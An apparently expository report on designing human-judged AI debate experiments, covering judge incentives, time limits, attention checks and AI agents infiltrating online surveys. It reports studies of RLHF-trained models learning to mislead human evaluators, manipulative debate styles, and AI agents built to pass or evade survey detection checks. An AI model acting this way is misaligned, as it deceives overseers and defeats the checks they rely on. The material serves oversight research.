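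Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the researchers had not considered when they set the charge. For example, a judge who is 90% sure might continue only if another round would bring them to 95%. That improvement is worth 0.18 points, so the judge is treating a round as a loss of 0.18 points, 0.05 from the charge and 0.13 from the effort. This judge would stop too early even if there were no charge, and the experimenter would have to reward them for continuing.

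Participants could log in whenever they liked, so another round sometimes meant a long wait, and returning to a half-forgotten story is tedious even for a judge paid by the hour. The judge of "The Cool War" debate apologised for overlooking the mention of arms and wrote that they weren't sure "where I was mentally last week".

However, effort alone doesn't explain why judges stayed longer in the other three formats. They faced the same charge there, and the extra rounds often brought little new evidence. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. After eleven speeches, the judge in the "Cool War" consultancy scored below −1.8. Meetings to review past sessions included advice to consider ending an uninformative session with low confidence.

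A simpler explanation is that judges continued until they felt sure and mostly ignored the charge. A persuasive opening can make a judge feel sure after one round, but a judge who thinks a consultant might be hiding something keeps asking questions. Judges said consultancy felt harder because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or withholding evidence. Hourly pay also worked against the charge by rewarding judges for staying.

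Judges' experience may also have mattered. The team began collecting human debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July. By then, many judges had practised on human debates but were still learning when to give up in the other formats.

The experiment can't show which explanation is right because every judge faced the same charge. It also can't show how much the leaderboard helped, since every judge was ranked. A leaderboard probably works better for competitive debaters who meet regularly than for crowd workers who judge only one debate. It can also motivate judges less once they fall far behind.

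To reduce early stopping, Michael and colleagues propose requiring another round after the opening speeches and whenever the judge switches sides. This would have prolonged about a third of the human debates that judges got wrong. Judges could still skip the extra speeches, but the rule doesn't depend on them noticing that they might be wrong. Judges who tend to stay too long need a different rule, such as a maximum number of rounds.

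### Fixing the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues gave every debate three rounds. Fixing the number ensures that differences in accuracy don't come from some judges asking for more speeches than others. It also makes the cost predictable and lets the experimenter prepare finished transcripts.

The main drawback of a fixed length is that nobody can answer the last speech, so a dishonest debater can save a false claim for that speech. Michael and colleagues left the length open so that debaters always had to expect a reply. They argue that this pressure may have produced more honest and useful arguments than a fixed length would have.

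The debaters, rather than the judge, can decide when an open debate ends. In pilot experiments, Michael and colleagues let the debaters continue until both agreed to stop, without input from the judge. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing the argument was to someone who hadn't. In other debates, the two sides kept returning to the same dispute, and the judge's basic confusions went unresolved.

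There is little evidence that adding a round to a fixed-length debate improves accuracy. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from a second round of counter-arguments in their two-turn study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained one set of AI debaters for single-turn debates and another for two turns. Its judge, also a language model, was equally accurate on both kinds of debate.

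Extra rounds could be more useful when judges can ask questions. The writers in the two-turn study prepared their counter-arguments in advance, so they couldn't supply a missing passage that the judge wanted to see, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges could request one. To keep costs predictable and still allow useful questions, an experimenter could require two rounds and let the judge request up to two more. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds with a standard deviation of 1.1, so a four-round cap would have affected only a minority of judges.

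### Forty seconds with a story

The QuALITY dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest example of a time limit reducing accuracy. Some Mechanical Turk workers had 40 seconds to skim or search a text of 1,500 to 6,000 words, then five more seconds to choose among four answers. Others could read for as long as they liked.

The two groups earned similar hourly rates. Timed workers received $2.25 for ten questions plus 20 cents for each correct answer, or about $17 an hour. Their average bonus of $1.03 implies about five correct answers out of ten. Untimed workers received $6.50 for reading a text and answering 20 questions. They earned another 50 cents whenever both their answer and their opinion on whether the question was clear matched the majority. This came to about $16 an hour.

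The hard subset, which most timed workers got wrong, makes up half the finished dataset. When three new workers without a time limit answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority answer was correct on 93.5% of questions overall and 89.1% of those in the hard subset.

This difference exaggerates the effect of time on typical questions, because Pang and colleagues paid their question writers extra for questions that timed readers got wrong and untimed readers got right. They also discarded questions that most untimed readers found unclear. The dataset shows that time can matter a lot when a question requires reading the whole text. Debate judges may need less time because the debaters find the relevant passages for them.

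Workers who read without a time limit also took only 50 to 60 minutes for 20 questions, or three minutes or less per question, because they could use one reading for all of them. Debate experimenters can't easily spread the time over several questions like this, since a judge who has heard one debate about a story already knows part of the plot. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story.

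### A 90-second debate

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a time limit to create the gap in knowledge between judges and debaters. Their 194 Mechanical Turk workers could see the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. They then had 30 more seconds to choose between two answers.

Each worker answered some questions with only the story, some with added quotations that a professional writer had selected for each answer, and some with both the quotations and a written argument of up to 500 characters per answer. Workers were right on 63% to 70% of questions with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The quotations helped, but adding arguments had no clear benefit.

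The time limit may have hidden a benefit of the arguments, because reading them left judges less time to search the story. Michael and colleagues suspect these judges paid little attention to the arguments for this reason. In a survey, workers who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Parrish and colleagues chose a low base and a generous bonus to discourage guessing. But a worker who guessed would still average 35 cents per question, and one who read and got 70% right would average 43 cents. The extra 8 cents for about a minute of reading works out to less than $5 an hour, while someone guessing could answer several questions in that minute. The threat of losing access to the task after failing hidden test questions probably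 did more to keep workers honest.

Most workers didn't use all the time they had. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with quotations, and 57 with both quotations and arguments. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate, though slow and fast workers may differ in other ways.

### Evaluators misled within three minutes

A later study used longer time limits and much higher pay. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two small language models, one to answer QuALITY questions and the other to write programs. People then judged whether each model's work was correct, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which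 they could run on their own test cases.

Training barely improved the models' work, but it made their errors more convincing. Evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers to reading questions before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models were weak by current standards, so the exact rates are of historical interest.

The short time limits could explain the result, but low pay probably doesn't. For each reading question, evaluators earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong, or $30 to $60 an hour. On average, they used the full three minutes. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540).

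The time limits are harder to rule out as a cause. They were the same before and after training, so they alone can't explain the increase, but the trained model's errors may have taken longer to find. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators had time to write. With half an hour per program, evaluators might have caught most of the errors from both models. Wen and colleagues list the time limit as a limitation of the study and didn't compare different limits.

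The programmers' pay also discouraged them from admitting that they had run out of time. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, one given with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2. A programmer who had no idea which verdict was correct would therefore average $5 by guessing and claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidences as probabilities.

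The main published criticism concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model, which scored answers during training, wasn't given the stories. A model trained this way had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it learned to give answers that sounded right. The critics fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to mislead the reward model, but they didn't repeat the tests with people.

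In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defends hiding the story from the reward model by arguing that real supervisors with limited time can't check long texts either. But the human evaluators in their study could search the story for three minutes. Hiding the story from the reward model assumes a supervisor who never opens it, which is more extreme than assuming one with limited time.

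The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models. It has less effect on the finding that judges approved nearly two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, even though they were paid well and used all their time. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a bonus will make up for a three-minute limit.

### Setting a limit from pilot times

The safest way to choose a time limit is to time careful judges working without one. Suppose that in a pilot, three-quarters of judges finish a debate within 11 minutes and nine-tenths within 15. An 11-minute limit would cut off a quarter of the judgments, probably including many of the hardest debates. Raising the limit to 15 minutes would add at most four minutes to each of those judgments and nothing to the rest. The average judgment would take at most one minute longer, which costs no more than 30 cents at $18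 an hour.

Pilot times are less informative if the pilot already has a limit, since people adjust their pace to the time available. In that case, the experimenter can try several limits and compare accuracy. For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues began with 60 seconds. Several judges complained that they couldn't finish the arguments, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds on half the questions in the next round and 120 seconds on half in the round after that. Accuracy rose only slightly between 60 and 90 seconds and was a little lower at 120 than at 90, so the researchers chose 90 seconds for the main study.

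This pilot was a sensible check, but it tested a narrow range of time limits. Nobody can read a story of several thousand words in two minutes, so the results don't show how accurate judges would be if they had time to finish it. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even 120 seconds may have been too short. The accuracy of untimed QuALITY readers suggests that judges would do much better with enough time. A pilot should therefore include at least one limit that lets judges read everything the experimenter wants them to consider. It should also assign the limits at random, because judges in later rounds have had more practice.

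During the main study, the experimenter should track what share of judges reach the time limit. If most of them use all their time, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, the limit is probably affecting the verdicts. The experimenter should also record unfinished judgments separately from wrong ones. Parrish and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, which makes a judge who ran out of time indistinguishable from one who believed the false argument.

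## Long transcripts, attention checks and excluded judges

Even without a time limit, judges may not read the whole transcript. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. The table uses these rates to estimate reading times for three transcripts, and gives the cost of the average time at the wages Liu's and Khan's teams paid.

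| Transcript | Average reading time | Range for most adults | Cost at $18 an hour | Cost at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 words | 2.5 minutes | 2.0 to 3.4 minutes | $0.76 | $1.47 |
| 1,000 words | 4.2 minutes | 3.3 to 5.7 minutes | $1.26 | $2.45 |
| 5,000 words | 21 minutes | 17 to 29 minutes | $6.30 | $12.25 |

These figures are for a single reading. Judging takes longer because a judge also has to compare quotations and reread disputed points. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments over more than a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each if those hours cover every judgment. The longest transcripts in their main trial take less than four minutes to read once. Judges spent some of the remaining time writing explanations and waiting for the AI debaters to reply.

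A judge on a fixed fee who is willing to spend five minutes can finish a 1,000-word transcript but only about a quarter of a 5,000-word one. The judge is unlikely to make up the difference by reading a little faster. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have different "gears", except that reading differs from scanning. A hurried judge probably scans, and can easily miss a sentence that decides the debate.

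### Short and long arguments

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of argument length before their main trial. One experiment, with 32 questions and 578 judgments, compared arguments limited to 80 to 110 words with arguments limited to 300 to 350. Each debate had two debaters and three rounds, so the short debates had 480 to 660 words and the long ones 1,800 to 2,100. Judges took about six minutes longer to read a long debate, which cost about $3.40 more at their wage.

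The extra reading doesn't seem to have made much difference. Judges' accuracy in finished debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout the experiments. But the 578 judgments covered both debate and consultancy, so each combination of format and length had only about 145 if they were evenly divided. With so few, a difference of five percentage points could easily go undetected.

When every argument had the same word limit, a debate gave the judge twice as much to read as a consultancy, because it had two debaters. Khan and colleagues worried that the extra text alone might explain debate's advantage. In their next experiment, they let consultants write 300 words for every 150 from a debater, and judges were still more accurate in debates.

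Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 56% found longer debate arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. In the same survey, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. The judges answered before the length experiment, when the researchers had set no word limits, so they were comparing whatever lengths they had happened to see. Crowd judges paid a fixed fee might have been less keen on extra reading, and arguments that feel easier to judge don't necessarily lead to better verdicts.

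Length helps when it adds new evidence. In the same survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations, which the honest debater often chose badly. With more room, a debater can include the missing passage and enough of the plot for a judge who hasn't read the story.

Extra words can also make a weak case look thorough. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which AI debaters wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words and a language model judged them. Debaters who wrote more got higher ratings, and the researchers found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Adding rounds didn't help model judges either. In debates of up to six rounds, weaker judges became less accurate after the second round.

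People may have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues made one side of some debates needlessly wordy, and human verdicts shifted towards that side by about 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so chance could explain the shift. The wordy side also had one extra supporting reason, which may have swayed some judges.

An experimenter could therefore set a strict limit on the debaters' own words and a looser one on new quotations. Debaters could then add missing evidence but would have less room to repeat themselves.

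### Six ways to check whether a judge read the debate

Experimenters can't directly observe whether judges read a transcript, so they use checks that a careless judge is likely to fail. Liu and colleagues used several such checks on their 400 Prolific participants.

Comprehension questions can cover the instructions or the debate itself. Liu and colleagues asked participants about the aim of the task before showing them the debate. Anyone who gave two wrong answers could not continue and received no pay. After the verdict, participants chose among four answers to the question "What happened in the story?" For one story, the correct answer was that a valuable necklace went missing. Only two of the 400 failed.

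The low failure rate is weak evidence that the other judges read carefully. A judge who read only the first speech would know about the necklace, and one who read nothing would guess correctly a quarter of the time. A question about the final rebuttal would be a stricter test, but some careful readers with poor memories would also fail it.

An instructed-response item specifies which option participants should choose, for example "Select 'slightly agree' for this question." It catches people who click through a questionnaire without reading it. But the instruction is usually in the questionnaire, so a judge can skip the whole debate and still pass. Putting the instruction in a speech would solve this problem, but it would interrupt the argument and reveal to judges that they are being tested.

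Minimum viewing times stop judges from clicking straight through. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants opened six speeches one at a time. Each speech started a countdown based on a reading speed of 600 words per minute, and participants had to wait for it to finish and mark the speech as read before opening the next. The countdowns totaled between 61 and 83 seconds, which implies debates of roughly 610 to 830 words. An average reader needs 2.6 to 3.5 minutes to read that much. A judge could therefore save about two minutes by moving on as soon as each countdown ended, and could also get through without reading the speeches at all.

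To catch judges who skim, the experimenter can calculate each person's reading speed and exclude anyone above a limit. Liu and colleagues excluded 29 people who reached 400 words per minute. This limit is generous, since the British Psychological Society quotes Brysbaert as calling even a target of 300 "unrealistic for the majority of people". An average reader would have to skip about 40% of the words to reach 400, so a judge could ignore both rebuttals and still pass. A lower limit would catch more skimmers but also exclude more people who read quickly. The experimenter can't use a speed limit to catch a judge who leaves the page open while doing something else.

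Written explanations show whether a judge can connect the verdict to the evidence, and they also reveal accidental choices. In 4% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the explanation showed that the judge had meant to choose the other answer. Liu and colleagues made explanations optional, and about a third of participants wrote nothing. One who wrote an explanation admitted to "just going with my gut" because they identified with a suspect's reserved manner.

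Requiring judges to explain their verdicts has two drawbacks. A fluent writer can invent a good reason for a guess, and having to give reasons may make judges read more carefully. That helps if the aim is accurate verdicts, but the results may be too optimistic if the judges stand in for overseers who won't have to explain themselves.

Showing judges the same debate twice tests their consistency. A judge who flips a coin will give conflicting verdicts about half the time, so two repeated debates would miss a quarter of such judges, and three would miss an eighth. The extra reading is expensive, and people may remember their first answer, so this check is better suited to judges who work for several weeks. The check also misses consistent mistakes. A judge who always believes the first speaker will pass unless the experimenter reverses the speaking order in the repeat. Khan and colleagues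 showed their model judges each debate in both orders.

### What Liu and colleagues found among the judges who passed

For each of four detective stories, Liu and colleagues paired the culprit with the innocent suspect readers had most often accused, and had a language model write speeches accusing each one. The first two speeches presented facts, the next two made the accusations, and the last two were rebuttals.

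To create the manipulated debates, they rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles: the needless length described above, impressive jargon, a logical fallacy, or anchoring, which kept returning to facts from the opening speech. This gave 64 manipulated debates and four plain ones. Participants never saw the original stories.

Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used a manipulative style, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. The average shift towards the side using the manipulative style was half of this 17-point gap, or 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a significant effect when considered separately.

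Judges of plain debates chose the first side 70.8% of the time, more often than judges of debates in which that side used a manipulative style. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the difference could be chance. Still, the evidence that verdicts depend on which side uses the tricks is stronger than the evidence that tricks work better than plain argument.

Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six language models and kept a manipulated version only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Randomly chosen examples of jargon or wordiness would therefore probably have less effect on people than the ones they kept.

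Only 30% of judges who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the side responsible. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them. But judges were asked about it after giving their verdict, so they may instead have been more inclined to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

The 369 judges who passed the checks were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. The choice of innocent suspect made the task hard, because many readers of the full story had suspected that person. With accuracy this low, it would be wrong to treat every mistake as a sign of inattention.

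Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They chose the first speaker about 61% of the time, almost as often when that speaker was wrong as when that speaker was right. A judge who stops paying attention partway through might behave like this, but so might one who reads everything and sticks with the first account.

However, the 22-point gap could reflect story difficulty as well as speaking order, because the accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the second pair was harder, accuracy on it would have been lower in any order. The six language models' verdicts are some evidence against this, since in the plain debates they were right in 8 of 12 verdicts on the second pair and only 5 of 12 on the first. But models and people may find different stories difficult.

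Khan and colleagues randomised the order of the answers and found little sign of position bias among people judging debates. Their debaters wrote each round simultaneously, which may have made order less important. The simplest way to settle whether order matters would be to run every detective story in both orders.

### How excluding judges can bias a comparison

Excluding judges who fail an attention check can create a difference between two groups where none exists. This can happen when the check comes after the groups have seen different material, because the material can affect who fails.

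Suppose an experimenter randomly gives 100 judges a short transcript and another 100 a long one. Each group contains 60 careful judges, who are right 80% of the time, and 40 careless ones, who are right 50% of the time. The transcript's length doesn't affect anyone's accuracy, so both groups are right 68% of the time. But the long transcript is more tedious, so more of the careless judges who receive it fail the reading check.

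| | Short transcript | Long transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all 100 judges | 68% | 68% |
| Careless judges excluded | 10 | 30 |
| Judges who remain | 60 careful, 30 careless | 60 careful, 10 careless |
| Accuracy after exclusions | 70% | 76% |

The long transcript now appears to improve accuracy by six points, but only because more careless judges were excluded from that group. Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, and after the exclusions they no longer were. The same would happen in a comparison of debate with consultancy if judges who skim were more likely to fail the check in one format.

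A check before random assignment can't cause this problem. It changes who takes part, but it removes the same kinds of people from both groups. Liu and colleagues' question about the instructions came before assignment, because they assigned debates in the order participants passed it. Their story question and reading-speed limit came after assignment.

The speed limit was also not part of Liu and colleagues' original plan. Before collecting data, they said they would exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but didn't specify either one. They added the limit of 400 words per minute afterwards, and it accounts for 29 of the 31 exclusions. There is no sign that they chose it to produce a particular result, but a limit of 350 or 500 would have removed different people. They disclose this change, along with a cut in the accuracy bonus from $1 to 50 cents to save money.

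Liu and colleagues report their main result only for the 369 judges who passed. Readers can calculate from the published counts how much the exclusions could have mattered. The researchers scheduled 160 people for debates with a manipulated first side and 160 for debates with a manipulated second side. They excluded 12 from the first group and 11 from the second, so the exclusion rates were nearly equal.

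| How the 23 excluded judges voted | Shift towards the manipulated side |
|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published result | 8.6 points |
| Half for each side | 8.0 points |
| All against the manipulated side | 4.4 points |
| All for the manipulated side | 11.6 points |

The third row describes an extreme and very unlikely case. Even then the shift stays positive, although it would no longer be statistically significant. If the excluded judges had voted roughly at random, as skimmers might, the result would hardly change. The main finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exclusions. Liu and colleagues have released the participants' responses and their analysis code, so another researcher could replace these bounds with an exact figure.

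The comparison between styles is more exposed to this bias. Someone who spends two minutes on a debate has a higher measured speed if the debate is longer, so a speed limit is more likely to exclude skimmers from the wordy debates. Liu and colleagues lost the most people from those debates, 8 of 80 compared with 15 of 240 for the other three styles. Chance could easily explain such a small difference, but it is in the expected direction.

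Experimenters who use reading checks after the debate should set the limits for passing in advance, publish the number of judges excluded from each group, and report results both for all judges and for those who passed. The results for all judges are the fair test of whether one format produces better verdicts than another from the people hired. Failure rates are also worth reporting as results, since a format that makes a quarter of judges skim has a serious practical problem.

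### Judges who ask a chatbot

Researchers designed most attention checks to catch bored people and simple bots. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete online surveys, which passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which is far weaker than current models.

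The agent passed almost every kind of check described above. It followed instructions, answered comprehension questions about a short text, and stayed on each page for a realistic reading time. It typed written answers one key at a time, with plausible mistakes and corrections. It also remembered its earlier answers, which would help it pass repeated questions. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

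Westwood showed in an experiment that such an agent can work, but didn't measure how many are taking part in real studies. ResearchDMR argues in a reply that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than going undetected on a platform such as Prolific, which tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. Human fraud is an older problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that much of what looked like bot activity came from people abroad with poor English who wanted the money.

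Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best estimate of how common AI agents are. They gave the same survey, containing 12 tests for AI, to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to participants on seven online platforms. Five of the tests caught many agents while rarely catching a real person. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of these five. The failure rates online varied widely:

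| Platform | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. Mechanical Turk's figure is alarming, but it doesn't cast doubt on older studies of pay there, which were done before language models could complete surveys. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

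These tests may miss a simpler form of cheating, where a real person copies the debate into a chatbot and submits its verdict. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, but it is common enough to be a concern for any experiment that requires written explanations.

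According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), asking people to justify their answers in their own words was the recommended way to catch automated responses until language models could write these justifications too. Experimenters can't rely on recognising AI-written answers by eye. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) cites a study in which readers correctly identified AI-written text only about 40% of the time.

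An accuracy bonus doesn't discourage this kind of cheating, because the experimenter pays for a correct verdict whoever reached it. If a chatbot judges better than a hurried person, the bonus encourages judges to use one. Experimenters can't detect the cheating from accuracy either. In Liu and colleagues' plain debates, the six language models were right in 13 of 24 verdicts (54%), close to the human rate.

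Chatbot verdicts could still distort the results. On Liu and colleagues' manipulated debates, the six models shifted by about 25 points on average, three times as much as the human participants, partly because the researchers had selected the debates for their effect on these models. If 6% of the participants had submitted verdicts from similar models, the shift among the rest would have been about 7.5 points instead of 8.6. If a third had done so, the chatbots could account for the entire effect. Nothing suggests that chatbot use was so widespread in this study, but debate experiments need to measure it.

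### Keeping AI out of the sample

Choosing a platform carefully is the easiest precaution, since Zhang and colleagues found that failure rates differed between platforms. Platforms also run their own checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test in which Prolific's authenticity checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific's own staff ran the test, and one of the five AI systems was an agent they had built, so the result needs independent confirmation.

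An experimenter can add the tests for AI use that worked best for Zhang and colleagues. The most effective one monitored typing for answers that appeared unusually fast, with an unnaturally even rhythm or with too few keystrokes. Another set a task that a language model can do but most people can't. Two others hid an instruction in transparent text, which people can't see but an AI agent reads and may obey.

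Hidden text is particularly suitable for debates because a judge who copies the transcript into a chatbot may also copy a hidden instruction, such as one telling the chatbot to mention an unlikely word in its explanation. This check would miss a judge who photographs the screen. It could also wrongly flag blind participants whose software reads the hidden text aloud, so the experimenter should not refuse payment on this evidence alone.

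Checks need to be tested on real people because some fail too many of them. Some of the less successful tests failed more than 16% of the people whom Zhang and colleagues tested in person. Even the five best would flag about 10 people in a sample of 400 that contained no AI. At Prolific's rate of 6%, they would flag 24.

Keeping attention checks secret and varied also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents. Another designer, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that escaped the four tests it attempted. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. Debate judging pays better, and at Liu and colleagues' rates the same agent would lose less than $2 per debate.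 A fall in the price of AI could make it profitable. Higher pay attracts careful judges but also makes sophisticated fraud more worthwhile.

Checks for AI use can bias a comparison in the same way as reading checks. A 5,000-word transcript gives judges more reason to use a chatbot than a 600-word one, so excluding chatbot users afterwards would remove more people from the group with the long transcript. It is safer to put a short typing task before random assignment and exclude people at that stage. During the debate, the software can record copying and pasting, and the experimenter can report how often it happened in each group without removing anyone from the main analysis.

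## Paying judges when answers are unknown or errors are rare

To pay judges a bonus for accuracy, a company has to know the correct answers, and people who oversee real AI systems often don't. If the company already knew which of a model's answers were correct, it wouldn't need anyone to judge debates about them. A company that doesn't know can still reward careful judging by finding out a few of the answers or by comparing judges with one another.

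In the earlier example, five more minutes of reading raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 80%. That time is worth $1.50 to the judge, so a $15 bonus for each correct verdict is just enough to repay it.

### Hidden test questions

The experimenter can mix in some debates whose answers are known and pay a bonus only on those. If a share h of the debates are tests, each correct test pays b, and careful reading costs c and raises accuracy by g, then reading every debate is worthwhile when

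h·b·g ≥ c.

If one debate in ten is a test, the bonus b has to be $150. A careful judge passes a test in 8% of debates, so the average bonus is still $12 per debate. The experimenter doesn't have to answer the other 90% of debates, but each judge's income depends on a few large payments.

Paying a bonus for reaching a single pass mark again costs less. If a judge reads 100 debates, ten of them tests, a bonus of about $510 for getting at least eight tests right is sufficient, and the average payment is $3.50 per debate.

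Reading carefully is a judge's best choice here, whatever other judges do, as long as no judge can tell which debates are tests. If everyone receives the same few tests, judges can identify them by comparing the debates they were given, then share the answers and skim the rest.

*Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a crowd task with one test question in every set, so that workers had to pay attention throughout. It cites a rule of thumb that 10% to 20% of questions should be tests. The correct answer was "yes" on some tests and "no" on others, which caught workers who always gave the same answer.

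In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried hidden tests on the kind of work that produces AI training data. They asked 90 Prolific workers to choose the safer of two chatbot responses in nine cases, two of which were tests. Workers who passed both tests received a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 workers, the tests looked like the other questions, while for the other 45 they included an instruction saying which response to pick.

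| Type of test | Accuracy on other questions, passed both tests | Accuracy on other questions, failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that realistic tests are better than instructions at identifying good workers. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was 11 points with realistic tests and 7 with instructions. But each worker answered only seven other questions, so chance could easily produce that 4-point difference. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether hidden tests made anyone work harder.

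They recommend tests that have clear answers and resemble the rest of the work. These aims can conflict in debates, because a debate with an obvious answer is easy to spot and easy to judge. Questions about a long story avoid this problem, since the answer can be clear to someone who has read the story but hard for the judge to determine.

Extra checks on a worker's output help less when pay depends on a pass mark than when it rises steadily with measured quality. With many checks, a careful worker is almost certain to pass, so they can safely ease off until their work is only just good enough. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can see quality directly. Using four times as many checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter when pay rises with quality, but only to about half with a pass mark.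 These results are mathematical and assume cautious workers who respond precisely to their incentives.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose checking whether workers agree with their own earlier judgments, which requires no answer key. Paying for consistency would be risky in a debate experiment, because a judge who always picks the longer argument is perfectly consistent.

### Auditing a random sample

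An experimenter can instead wait for the verdicts and then have an expert check a random few. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a rule that pays according to the expert's answer on audited items and a fixed amount on all others. Honest effort is the best choice when the probability of an audit is at least

c / (average audit pay for careful work − average audit pay for lazy work).

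If a correct verdict earns $75 when audited, careful reading adds an average of $7.50 per audited verdict, so the experimenter must audit one verdict in five. If it earns $150, one in ten is enough. If the expert is right only 90% of the time, the careful judge's advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, and the experimenter must audit one in eight at the $150 payment.

Judges can't recognise an audited debate in advance, because it is an ordinary debate. They could still coordinate on a shortcut, such as trusting the more fluent debater, if they knew that the expert also relied on it.

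Audits of debates about stories are affordable. Paying someone $18 an hour to read a 5,000-word story costs $6.30, so auditing one verdict in ten adds about 63 cents per debate. An audit of an advanced AI system's work could cost far more, and sometimes no expert can settle the question. Audits also delay payment, and delayed payment reduced effort in DellaVigna and Pope's study.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a similar system worked well over three years in a large class where students graded one another's assignments. Those students worked for marks, however, which an experimenter can give out more freely than $150 payments.

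### Paying judges to agree

The cheapest substitute for an answer key is a second judge. Under the simplest rule, a judge earns b if their verdict matches that of another randomly chosen judge who saw the same debate. Honest effort is an equilibrium if a judge who expects everyone else to read carefully does best by reading carefully too.

Suppose the other judge is right 80% of the time and the two make mistakes independently. A careful judge then matches the other with probability

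0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%,

and a judge who skims matches 62% of the time. The difference is 6 points, so b has to be $25 to repay the reading. A careful judge earns an average of $17, or $15.50 after subtracting the cost of the extra reading.

But if every judge picks whoever speaks first, they always match and earn $25 each without reading anything. Once the others do this, a judge who reads carefully loses money whenever the second speaker is right. Judges can arrive at such a rule without talking to each other, because the first speaker is an obvious choice.

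Paying judges for agreement can still work when reading is the most natural way to agree, as it was for QuALITY's untimed readers, who had the whole text. A debate judge has fewer ways to reach the truth and can more easily match other judges without reaching it, by relying on cues such as length, fluency and speaking order. Paying for agreement also penalises a lone dissenter who is right.

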